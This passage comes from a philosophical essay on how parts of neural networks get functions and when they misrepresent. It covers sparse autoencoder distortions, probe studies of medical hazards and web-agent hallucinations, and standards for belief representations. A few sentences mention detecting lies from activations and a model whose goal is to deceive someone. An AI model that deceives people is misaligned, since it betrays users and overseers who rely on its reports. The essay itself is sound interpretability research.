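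The first premise works for kettles, but it has an odd consequence for networks. If a researcher discovers the horse unit and tells the engineers, they gain the beliefs they lacked. If they then connect an alarm to the unit, it presumably has an intended job from then on, and its next response to a cow at night is a mistake, even though its identical earlier responses were not. A thing can acquire a job this way, as a stone does when someone uses it as a paperweight, but the premise would mean that nobody could discover an existing mistake in a part that no one had yet studied.

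### Deployment functions

Williams rejects the first premise. He starts with the whole system. In his account, it has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. So a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developer trained it only to predict the next token.

He then defines deployment functions for components. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. This doesn't require anyone to have beliefs about the component.

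Williams uses the analogy of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Modern research traced this to minerals in the concrete that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but Williams argues that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how the concrete did what the Romans wanted.

The history of brewing suggests a reply to a defender of Hurshman, who could say that the Romans were just lucky in their ingredients. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew about yeast, and if a batch stayed flat because the yeast had died, it seems natural to say that the yeast had failed to do its job. Because the brewers didn't know about yeast, they couldn't have named the part that failed, but that doesn't seem to be a reason to deny that a part failed.

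Williams's proposal is close to Cummins's account of causal roles, but it bases the choice of capacity on the purposes of designers, deployers and users, whereas Cummins left that choice to researchers. If the network's users want accurate pictures, the unit's role in turning night-time cows into horses isn't a deployment function.

He sets three requirements for a theory of functions meant to determine what the parts of AI systems represent. The first is normativity, meaning that a part can malfunction and not merely play a different role. The second is that the theory must allow for misrepresentation. On his account, a component misrepresents if it has the deployment function of carrying information about P and fails to do so. Selected functions also meet both requirements.

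Deployment functions meet the first requirement, with a small gap. A horse unit stuck at zero contributes nothing, so under a literal reading of the definition it has no function to fail at. Williams writes of components failing to make their "characteristic contribution", which suggests comparing the stuck unit with what it did before or with the same unit in undamaged copies. Craver relied on a similar comparison, but unlike Craver, Williams can also fault the response to the cow at night, because it makes the restored picture worse by the users' standard.

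A larger gap is that the definition doesn't settle what the unit is supposed to signal. The unit helps to restore pictures by signalling horses, and it signals horses by signalling manes and dark outlines, so both descriptions fit. In the concrete, the minerals form plates and the plates stop cracks, and we can call both of these functions. For the horse unit the choice matters, because when it responds to the cow it fails to signal a horse but succeeds in signalling a dark outline. So the dispute between Millikan and Neander over the frog returns even if everyone agrees on what the network is for.

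Now that a deployment function determines what counts as success, silencing the unit on the night-time cows could help choose between labels. If the users want faithful pictures of animals and silencing the unit makes the pictures more faithful, this supports the label "horse" over "horse or cow at night". It helps less in choosing between "horse" and "dark outline", because a unit that tracked dark outlines perfectly would spoil the same pictures. A defender could add that the unit should track whatever would make the system succeed most reliably, which favours horses, but this adds to the definition.

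### Whether history or purpose explains more

The third requirement is explanatory relevance, and Williams thinks that only deployment functions meet it. Interpretability researchers want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They mostly ask how a part helps with the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from what the part did during training. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* describes the field similarly, saying that researchers explain how a model performs a task, or why it fails, by describing it as representing features of its input.

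The example of the shop with discounts supports his view. If the shop ends the discounts on Monday, the 30 reduced totals are wrong from that morning, although neither the network nor its training has changed. A theory of selected functions still implies that the exceptions are working as they should, which would be no use to the shopkeeper.

But predicting failures is one of the aims on Williams's own list, and for that, a network's training history can be more useful than purpose. The doctors' purpose makes it a fault for a skin-lesion network to rely on surgeons' ink marks, but no one could predict from that purpose that the network would do so. A developer who knew that ink predicted the label in the training data could have expected it.

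P1's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme that includes Williams, lists as open questions how a system's tasks relate to its training objective and what part the intentions of designers and users play in shaping the functions of its components. One of its reasons for asking is that identifying what a diagnostic system represents could uncover hidden biases in it.

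### One state in two offices

Suppose two offices run identical copies of a language model. One office uses its copy to check school textbooks for false statements, and the other uses its copy to write alternate-history novels. Both enter only the sentence "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo", so every activation is the same in both copies.

The model has an internal state *k* between 0 and 1. On ordinary text, *k* is high for true sentences and low for false ones, but for this sentence it is 0.9. The checking office's software passes any sentence for which *k* is above 0.5. In the writing office, the model's later layers use *k* to decide what the next sentences can take for granted. A researcher lowers *k* to 0.1 in each office, with these invented results:

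| | Checking office | Writing office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *k* = 0.9 | The false sentence passes | The story continues with a French victory |
| *k* = 0.1 | The software flags the sentence | The story contradicts its own opening |
| Effect of lowering *k* | Better | Worse |

On Williams's account, *k* seems to have different contents in the two offices. It helps the checkers by carrying information about what happened in 1815, and the novelists by carrying information about what is true in the story. The value 0.9 is then a misrepresentation in the checkers' office but correct in the novelists'.

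Someone could reply that *k* represents the sentence as true of the real world in both offices and that only its usefulness differs, since the novelists benefit from a false state. Ruyant's discussion of maps gives this reply some support. A person who uses a map of Lisbon to find her way around Brussels is misusing it, and her use doesn't make it represent Brussels. Similarly, a novelist could borrow the map's street plan for an invented city, and it would still be a map of Lisbon.

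The map is a map of Lisbon because its makers drew it as one and people recognise it as one, but nobody drew *k*. If *k* has the same content in both offices, something other than the offices' purposes has to fix that content, and training is the obvious candidate. If post-training strengthened *k* because it helped the model give true answers, a selected-effect theorist can say that *k* is about the real world wherever people use the model. A theorist who relies on deployment functions alone has to accept that the content differs between the offices.

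That is a problem for interpretability. A researcher who studied *k* in a laboratory could publish what activates it and what it causes, and both offices could rely on her results. But the label "true" would apply only in the first office, so she would have to describe the state's content separately for each kind of customer.

The account does at least distinguish a change of content from a mere loss of usefulness. If lowering *k* had made no difference to the novels, *k* would have had no deployment function in the writing office, so it could not have represented anything correctly or incorrectly there.

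Ruyant argues, more radically, that a language model as a whole represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers constructed, and that users mostly generate fictitious members of that class. Talking to a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, although the text can have real effects once a person adopts it. On this view, both offices start with fiction, and the error comes when the checkers rely on it. This view of outputs is plausible, but it doesn't determine what *k* represents inside the model.

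### Users who want different things

The label "horse or cow at night" can fit a user's purpose, even though it looked artificial as a rival to "horse". Suppose a farmer has a field that horses must never enter and that cows must leave at sunset. She wants an alarm for exactly the animals the label covers. A zoologist counting wild horses uses the same network, and both rely on whether the horse unit fires. If it fires for a cow at night, that is an error for the zoologist but what the farmer wants.

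Williams's definition covers anyone who designs, deploys or uses a system, and it doesn't rank them, so the network has both functions. One could accept this and always specify whose purpose makes something an error. People already do this with weeds, since a plant can be a weed to one gardener and a crop to another. Whether the unit was wrong about the cow would then have a definite answer for each user, but no answer independent of anyone's purpose.

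This works less well when someone's purpose is bad. A fraudster might use a chatbot to write false medical advice. If the chatbot adds an accurate warning, the part responsible has malfunctioned relative to his purpose, because it interfered with what he uses the chatbot to do. Most people would rather say that he is misusing the chatbot.

Ruyant argues that views based only on users' intentions can't account for misuse, and he discusses an alternative in which norms of appropriate use determine what something represents. Makers, institutions or established practice can set these norms. For example, the Lotka–Volterra equations represent predators and prey because scientists accept that use. On this view, the fraudster's purpose wouldn't count, because it breaks the norms. The farmer is a harder case. If the manufacturer sold the network for counting horses, her use is either a misuse or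 the start of a new practice, and it may be unclear for years which it is.

Purposes can also be vague, or change. Someone who opens a general chatbot to pass the time may have no view about whether its next anecdote should be true. If the anecdote is false, there may be no fact about whether the model has made an error, just as there may be no fact about whether a doodle is a good likeness. In the shop, the change of purpose was sharp and caused no difficulty. Deployment functions seem only as definite as the purposes behind them. This is acceptable in a theory of artefacts, but awkward for someone who expected a determinate fact about each internal state.

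Even a pre-trained language model that nobody has deployed has designers. Ruyant describes how they prepare the training text by removing duplicated paragraphs, insults and "low quality" writing, judging quality partly by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Later fine-tuning is aimed more clearly at particular uses, such as chatbots. The pre-trained model therefore reflects some purposes, but these can fairly be described either as "predict text like this" or as "serve as raw material for a chatbot". A state that helps to predict a common falsehood can count as correct under one description and wrong under the other.

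A developer testing a model before release can avoid most of this difficulty by making her verdict conditional. She can conclude that a state would be in error if the company deployed the model to check facts, then use that conclusion to decide whether to deploy it. A network that appeared by chance, as Swampman did, would have no deployment function until somebody found a use for it, but it could be judged conditionally in the same way.

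### Written specifications

Developers can make their purposes less vague by writing them down. Some publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Such a document is good evidence of what the designers want, because it has a date and anyone can compare the model's behaviour with it. It is also a clear example of developers setting norms of use.

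How much a specification settles depends on its wording. A specification might say, "When a user asks a factual question, give an answer only if you are at least 75% confident, and otherwise say that you don't know." If a model guesses a stranger's birthday when its internal signal accurately shows 20% confidence, the answer breaks this clause, even if the date happens to be right. The clause also helps locate the fault within the model, in whichever part failed to act on the signal.

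Another imagined clause is "Be helpful, and use good judgement about what the user wants." A teacher asks for a lively story about Waterloo for her history class, and the model invents a conversation between Napoleon and a drummer boy. She might want fiction, or she might expect every event to have happened. The clause requires the model to find out or guess which she wants, but it doesn't determine whether a state that represents the conversation as real is an error. A longer clause could settle this case, but the same problem would arise with some other request.

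Both clauses concern what the system does. A specification of this sort couldn't sensibly include a rule for *k* or the horse unit, since its writers don't know which parts a future model will have. Someone has to use Williams's second definition to get from the clause to the component, which again raises the question of whether the unit should signal horses or dark outlines. A specification can also conflict with what a deployer wants. If the textbook office tells the model to flag every doubtful sentence and the developer's instructions are to avoid unnecessary warnings, somebody has to decide which instruction takes priority. The developer could rank the instructions in the specification, which would settle the purpose for anyone who accepts the developer's authority to do so.

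### Standards that start from people's minds

Many naturalistic theorists would object to deployment functions. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, describes Neander's theory as relying only on properties that the natural sciences recognise and that aren't about anything. An engineer's intention to detect horses doesn't qualify, because it is already about horses. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) likewise stresses that the functions in Dretske's theory belong to the natural world and aren't relative to some person.

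The best reply is that one theory, perhaps based on evolution and learning, can explain how people's intentions get their content, and a second can explain how artefacts get functions from those intentions. This is circular only if the first theory relies on the second. People are part of nature, and what an engineer wanted is a fact about her that other people can get wrong. An archaeologist who mistakes a loom weight for a fishing weight is wrong about its function, even though that function depended entirely on human purposes. Similarly, an interpretability researcher can't make the horse unit right or wrong just by choosing how to describe it.

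Explicit intentions may not always be necessary either. *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* discusses an artefact whose designers had explicitly considered which configurations would be incorrect. It argues that the artefact's compensatory mechanisms imply the same standard, because they work to keep it directed at the same thing, and that evolved systems can keep themselves directed in this way without a designer. This argument may apply to a navigation system that corrects its own position. The denoising network has no such mechanisms, so its standard would still have to come from people or from its training.

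The reply can't provide a state that is wrong "by its own lights", which is what Petersen was looking for. This matters most when a system does something that nobody wanted. The maze agents, for example, sometimes walked past the cheese to the corner. Suppose one of them has a state that marks where the corner is, and its developer deployed it to fetch cheese. That state contributes nothing to the agent's deployment function, so it has no deployment function of its own, and on Williams's account there is nothing it could be wrong about. Yet a researcher who wants to predict where the agent will go needs to know whether the state marks the corner in the right place.

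An account based on selected functions handles this case better. Heading for the corner helped the agent during training, so the state could have acquired the function of marking the corner then. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests this kind of account when it treats trained weights as encoding the functions a model was selected to perform. Landau and Keren allow content to arise through learning, design and stabilisation, so a theorist could draw on both sources, letting training determine what the state is about and deployment determine whether the agent has succeeded. If the agent then walks past the cheese to the corner, its state may be accurate even though the agent has failed at its developer's task of fetching the cheese.

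## Kinds of failure and the experiments that separate them

An agent can walk past the cheese while its internal state is accurate, and nobody could tell that from its route. Mismatches inside a network raise the same difficulty, because one symptom can have several causes. Suppose a deployer has settled the standard by deciding that the horse unit should signal horses and nothing else. A researcher's records then show the unit active for a picture without a horse, or silent for a picture with one. There are at least five possible explanations:

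1. The unit is working as trained, and it makes some mistakes because avoiding them would have cost more elsewhere.
2. The picture is unlike anything in the training data.
3. Something has damaged the weights or the hardware since training.
4. The network has a correct state about the animal, but later components ignore it.
5. The tool that produced the records has distorted what the network is doing.

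The remedies differ, since new training pictures won't repair a chip, and a better tool won't change what the network does.

### A detector that is wrong four times in five

Imagine a railway company that uses a network to watch for horses on its line. A missed horse costs the company 9 units, and stopping a train for nothing costs 1. If *p* is the probability of a horse given what the camera shows, staying silent costs 9*p* on average and raising the alarm costs 1 − *p*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

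1 − *p* < 9*p*, which means *p* > 0.1

Suppose one dim shape in five is a horse, so *p* = 0.2. Over 1,000 such shapes, a detector that always fires raises 800 false alarms, for a total penalty of 800. A detector that never fires is right 800 times but misses 200 horses, for a total penalty of 1,800. The best detector for this railway therefore fires at every dim shape and is wrong four times in five, even though no part of it has malfunctioned.

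An engineer can make the loss count each missed horse nine times as heavily as a false alarm. Training then pushes the network towards the low threshold, and someone who saw only the firing record might think the unit is broken or polysemantic. She might also decide that the unit means "at least a 10% chance of a horse", in which case all 800 alarms were correct. That label is harder to dismiss than "horse or cow at night", because it explains why the threshold is where it is.

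Counting horses can still show that the unit is at fault. If only one dim shape in twenty is a horse, the average loss is 0.95 for sounding the alarm and 0.45 for staying silent, so the unit fires when it shouldn't, even on the more lenient label. The count has to cover many similar shapes, because a single false alarm is consistent with almost any threshold. The company also has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is. If both were equally bad, the right threshold would be 0.5, and a unit that fired at 0.2 would be set too low.

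### Malfunction in an undamaged network

Engineers can check for damage without any theory of content, by comparing the weights with a saved copy and running the same picture on a second machine. The saved copy is the standard, so they only have to decide which copy is the right one. In a common 16-bit number format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 1.5 into about 0.006. If that happened to the horse unit's weight on dark outlines, the unit would stop responding to the cow at night, which would remove an error, but it would also stop responding to night-time horses whose manes don't show, which would add a new one.

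If the weights match and the machines' results agree, the network is doing exactly what training left it to do. On the view Petersen sets out in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a part can still malfunction, because training may have optimised it imperfectly. There seem to be at least three ways this can happen.

One kind of failure is interference. Networks can store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the directions for "horse" and "piano" have a cosine similarity of 0.1, where 0 means no overlap. A piano signal of strength 10 then adds 1 to the network's reading for "horse", and the network might restore a photograph of a piano with a faint mane. Nothing in the picture resembles a horse, so this looks more like a malfunction than the cow at night does.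 But it may be the same kind of tradeoff as the railway's false alarms, because training may have kept the overlap since pianos are rare and separating the directions further would have left less room for another concept.

Another kind of failure is a leftover from earlier training, such as the memorised sums that training was still removing from the modular-addition network. A leftover part may raise the loss on new inputs, but more training would have removed it, so "vestigial" may describe it better than "broken".

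The strongest candidate is a mismatch between two parts of the network. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the network, and the horse unit's usual activity for one horse rises from 1 to 2. A later component still treats anything above 1.5 as two horses. Both parts follow their weights, but the later component now responds to one horse as if there were two. This mismatch raises the loss, so fine-tuning would normally correct it, and it would survive mainly on kinds of pictures that the fine-tuning data left out.

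An engineer who doesn't believe that parts of a network have functions could still describe all three cases fully, as overlap, residue and mismatch. Calling them malfunctions adds a claim about what the parts are for. One commenter under the dialogue objects to tying mistakes to optimisation at all, because people can mistake a comet for a star even though telling them apart never helped their ancestors. A defender of that link can reply that selection favoured good eyesight in general, which people now use to look at comets. The commenter also suggests that a purpose is a relation between a thing and whatever optimised it, rather than a property of the thing itself.

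### Distortions from sparse autoencoders

Before blaming the network, a researcher should check her instrument. A sparse autoencoder encodes a model's activations *a* as a longer, mostly zero list *f* and rebuilds them as *â*:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ), *â* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ

The entries of *f* are called latents, and researchers usually interpret each one as a feature. In the simplest version, training minimises ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ*Σ*f*. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the latents. The autoencoder's objective may therefore conflict with describing the model accurately.

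Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified such a conflict in *A is for Absorption*. When a model reads the word "short", two features should be present, one for the word itself and one for "starts with S". Suppose both have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. An autoencoder that represents them with two latents incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. If it instead uses a single latent for "short" that points halfway between the two directions, that latent needs a strength of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41*λ*. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the autoencoder lowers its loss by switching off the "starts with S" latent whenever the word is "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

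The researchers first produced this failure in a toy setting with four features they had defined. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed one feature so that it occurred only when a second, more common feature did. The common feature's latent stopped activating whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed in a direction that mixed the two features.

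They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by asking it for the first letters of words. In one autoencoder, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Latent 1085 pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe had found, but it was about five times as strong as latent 6510 usually was, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's spelling of the word far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

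The ablations show that the model had information about the S in "short" and used it, even though latent 6510 did not fire. Someone who looked only at that latent might conclude that the model had overlooked the letter. Chanin and colleagues could be sure that the latent should have fired because they could check the word's spelling. Nobody has a comparable standard for most of the features that researchers care about, such as deception, so it is much harder to interpret a latent that doesn't fire in those cases.

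Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds built by others, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. They think their measure underestimates it. The measure counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect, and it stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

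*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another distortion, which occurs when an autoencoder has fewer latents than the model has features. If two features tend to occur together, the autoencoder mixes parts of both into one latent. For a model that has seen horses mostly on grass, a "horse" latent could respond slightly to an empty field even if the model represents horses and grass separately. A network that had learned to rely on grass would produce the same response, so testing for hedging requires checking the latent against the model's own activations.

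Good reconstruction doesn't rule these distortions out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On activations from real language models, baselines with components frozen at random values did as well as fully trained autoencoders on several standard tests, including interpretability and causal editing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger set of artificial data, *SynthSAEBench*, with correlated and hierarchical features. They found that one design used the noise from overlapping features to improve its reconstruction without learning the features themselves.

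*HiPACE* (2026) proposes a condition under which a distortion of this kind lowers an autoencoder's loss. The autoencoder could represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, separately or through one shared "fruit" direction. If *k* members of the family are active and each differs from the shared direction by an amount *α*, separate latents add a penalty of *kλ* to the loss, while the shared one adds a penalty of *λ* plus a reconstruction error of *α*²*k*. The shared latent therefore gives a lower loss when *λ* exceeds *α*²*k*/(*k* − 1). With *α* = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.31 for five.

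*C²R* (2026) argues that absorption and feature splitting, where one latent divides into several narrower ones, both occur because the usual penalty treats each input separately. It adds a term that rewards consistency across inputs, and reports much less of both problems without worse reconstruction. This is encouraging, but the results on random baselines are a reason to confirm the improvement on data with known features.

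Calling a latent distorted also assumes that there is a right answer. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers often treat feature splitting as a defect because they assume that each network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network. On that view, "starts with S, except for 'short'" correctly describes latent 6510, and the problem is that the latent is a bad guide to the model's spelling. The toy setting does have a right answer, because Chanin and colleagues built the true features into it.

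### A name that the model recognises

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a mechanism behind some of the false answers given by the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model declined to answer a question about an invented person, but it made up an answer when the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features.

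The features can also misfire without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that recognising his name suppressed the model's tendency to decline, even though it couldn't recall any particular paper of his.

Whether those features were wrong depends on what they signal. They were right about Karpathy if they signal that a name is familiar, but wrong if they signal that the model can supply the answer. The interventions show that the features cause the model to attempt an answer, which is consistent with both interpretations. The record of who wrote the paper, which came from outside the model, shows only that the answer was false.

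The most likely explanation seems to be a false alarm from a mechanism working as trained, since a model that recognises a name can usually say something true about that person. Scoring that rewards guesses would lower the threshold for answering further. A researcher could test this in the same way as the railway's detector, by making the model answer questions about many people and counting how often it is right at each level of the features' activity. If it is usually right at the level that Karpathy's name produces, the mechanism is probably sound and he was an unlucky case, but if it is usually wrong, the threshold is too low for anyone who wants true answers.

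### Correct states that the model doesn't act on

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for internal knowledge behind language models' medical mistakes. They gave two models 400 descriptions of patients, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages. Three physicians judged 144 of the cases to be hazards that needed urgent attention. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, detected 65 of these, missed 79 and raised 40 false alarms. Weighted as in the railway example, these mistakes total 751 units, whereas calling every case a hazard would total 256, so avoiding false alarms doesn't justify the misses unless false alarms matter much more in a clinic.

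Linear probes on the same model did far better. The best had an AUROC of 0.982, so it scored a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45% detection rate from this figure and describe the result as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

That figure probably exaggerates the gap. AUROC and detection rate are different measures, and a probe that guessed at random would score 50% on AUROC. Basu and colleagues also note that they scored the model's answers with a keyword search, which missed advice such as telling someone to contact the patient's doctor. A better scoring program raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, or about 105 of the 144 hazards. Roughly half of the apparent misses were therefore scoring errors.

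The probe's score is also open to question. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, so a probe that only distinguished the physician's writing from real messages would score about 0.83. The actual probes scored higher, but they already reached 0.95 at layer 3 of 28, when the model had done little processing. They may have relied partly on vocabulary or style, after learning from the physicians' labels how these related to hazards.

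To establish that the model ignores a correct state, researchers also have to show that the state is one it can use. Information that no later component ever responds to isn't a representation in the strong sense, so the model can't be ignoring its verdict. The clearest evidence would be a state that guides the answer in some cases and not in others. Basu and colleagues' interventions bear on this, since they tried four ways of making the models act on what the probes or other tools had found:

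| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing labelled concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at high strength (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering towards correct detections (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

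Steerling-8B, the second model, passes its computations through a layer of 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Changing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 mistakes, but changing random concepts corrected at least as many, so the corrections are no evidence that the labelled concepts control the answer.

The best method added a direction to Qwen's activations, calculated from the difference between the hazards it had caught and those it had missed. At high strength, it corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the correct detections. This suggests the model can use something along that direction, but the counts cover only hazards, so they don't show how many harmless cases the steered model would have flagged. A random direction did as well at low strength and worse at medium strength. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test one at the highest strength.

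Basu and colleagues suggest that the sparse autoencoder had no effect because later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor. They trained it on only about 63,000 activations, and an average of 1,455 of its latents were active at once, compared with 59 in the autoencoder that showed absorption for "short". A null result from such an autoencoder gives little evidence about whether the model uses the information.

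### Buttons that aren't on the page

AI agents that operate websites sometimes try to use a button or search box that doesn't exist. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, using a version of Qwen 2.5 7B on live websites. At each step, they gave the agent a list of available actions and counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated. In one case, the agent was looking for a used Tesla on a car dealer's site and tried to type into a search box when it should have clicked a link marked "Shop".

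This standard is unusually clear because a computer can compare each action with the list, but it still comes from whoever built the list. If their program had missed a real search box, an agent that used the box would count as hallucinating.

A linear probe could partly predict a hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. This doesn't show that the agent represented the button as missing. The probe was trained to predict mistakes, and it could do so by detecting an unusual page or a plan that often goes wrong. An activation pattern can be a reliable sign of an error without representing the fact that the agent got wrong.

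Aghzal and colleagues trained another probe at the point where the agent starts to specify the page element. Steering along that probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the hallucinations and turned 7% of the valid actions into hallucinations. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of hallucinations would fall from about 33% to 10%. When they presented the same list as numbered text instead of JSON, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The information about available actions hadn't changed, so the direction had depended partly on the format. A researcher who used the probe as a warning system might mistake its failure on unfamiliar input for a change in the agent.

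They had less success in finding the components responsible. Their best adjustment to selected components corrected 8.9% of the hallucinations and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. Corrupting the list of actions lowered the probability of the invented action "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they corrupted the task description. The agent was therefore using the list in some way even when it named an action that wasn't on it, which counts against the simplest version of an ignored state. The result doesn't show which property of the list caused the error.

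Aghzal and colleagues observed that the agent often committed to a strategy, such as searching, that the site didn't support. This could be a mechanism working as trained, since many websites have search boxes, or one being applied to unfamiliar pages. Telling which would require a record of the training data, which they didn't have.

### What tests of belief can show

The medical study, like many projects that try to detect lies from a model's activations, comes close to attributing beliefs to a model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and each requirement helps assess a different explanation of a mismatch.

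Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the state should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. An interpreter learning an unknown language has to start in a similar way, by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. Once a method works on easy questions, researchers can apply it elsewhere to look for false beliefs. But many other properties coincide with truth on easy questions, including "true and easy to verify online". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that another team trained on sentences without negations. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something other than truth, so their mistakes were not evidence that the model had false beliefs.

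A model trained on misleading text could also have reasonable beliefs that are false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but rejected this mainly because reasonableness is harder to test and explains less about why models succeed. The distinction is still useful for diagnosis, because a model that repeats a falsehood found throughout its training data may be working as trained, and the remedy is better data.

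Coherence requires a state to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. The decoded belief in "the cup is to the right of the dog" should be as strong as the decoded belief in "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. A failure shows that something is wrong in the model or in the probe, but not which one. Passing proves little, because a state that tracked what most people in the West believe could be nearly as coherent as one that tracked truth.

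Uniformity means that the same way of decoding works across subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity. The requirement is mainly practical. If a probe developed on geography works equally well on chemistry and medicine, its failure on a new subject is less likely to be an artefact of the probe. A model could still track the truth in a different way for each subject, but researchers would then need a separate check for each.

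The use criterion requires a state to guide what the model does, so it bears directly on states the model ignores. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the answer changes from the umbrella to the newspaper, the model was probably using that belief. The test is harder for beliefs than for grammar because a belief has no fixed effect. True beliefs also help a model whose goal is to deceive someone, so researchers need to know the model's goal before they can predict the effect of changing a belief.

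A state could meet all four requirements to a high degree and still be wrong about a particular statement. That would be a good example of misrepresentation, because the same state is accurate about other statements and guides the model's answers. The facts then determine whether the state is wrong, but people have chosen to judge it by the facts rather than by what most websites say, and have chosen test questions on which the two differ.

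### Ruling out the explanations

A researcher who finds a mismatch should write down what she expects the feature to signal and how she knows whether it was present, since without this there is no mismatch to explain. She can then work through the five explanations, starting with those that are cheapest to exclude:

| Explanation | Evidence against it | What someone has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
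| Distortion by the tool | A second method finds the same activity, and changing the model's own activations has the predicted effect | Independent labels for the feature, such as correct spelling |
| Damage | The weights match the saved copy, and another machine gives the same result | Which copy is the right one |
| Ignored correct state | No usable state carries the right answer, or the model acts on the one that does | Labels for the right answer, and the task |
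| Unfamiliar input | The training data contain many similar inputs, and the feature responded to them in the same way | Which similarities matter |
| Working as trained | The error persists where training, by its own costs, favoured the opposite response | The purpose of the training, if the loss doesn't settle it |

The evidence is rarely conclusive, because a weak probe can miss a correct state and one that is too powerful can compute the answer itself. Testing the state on inputs the model answers correctly helps with both problems. If changing the state alters those answers and a random change of the same size doesn't, the model can use the state. The researcher can then ask why the state has no effect on the input the model got wrong.

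Every new photograph differs from the training data in its pixels, and the horse on sand was a familiar animal against an unfamiliar background. An engineer can find out which differences matter by changing them one at a time. If the unit responds normally once the engineer replaces the sand with grass, the background made the picture unfamiliar to this network.

Suppose that, in the case of the cow at night, two methods agree that the horse unit fired, the weights match the saved copy, and no usable state in the network identifies a cow. Suppose also that the training data contain thousands of dark four-legged outlines, 30% of them horses, and that the loss counted a missed horse nine times as heavily as a false alarm. The researcher can then say with some confidence that the unit raised a false alarm while working as trained. But if her client is the farmer who wants an alarm for both horses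 and night-time cows, the alarm was correct and there was no failure to investigate.
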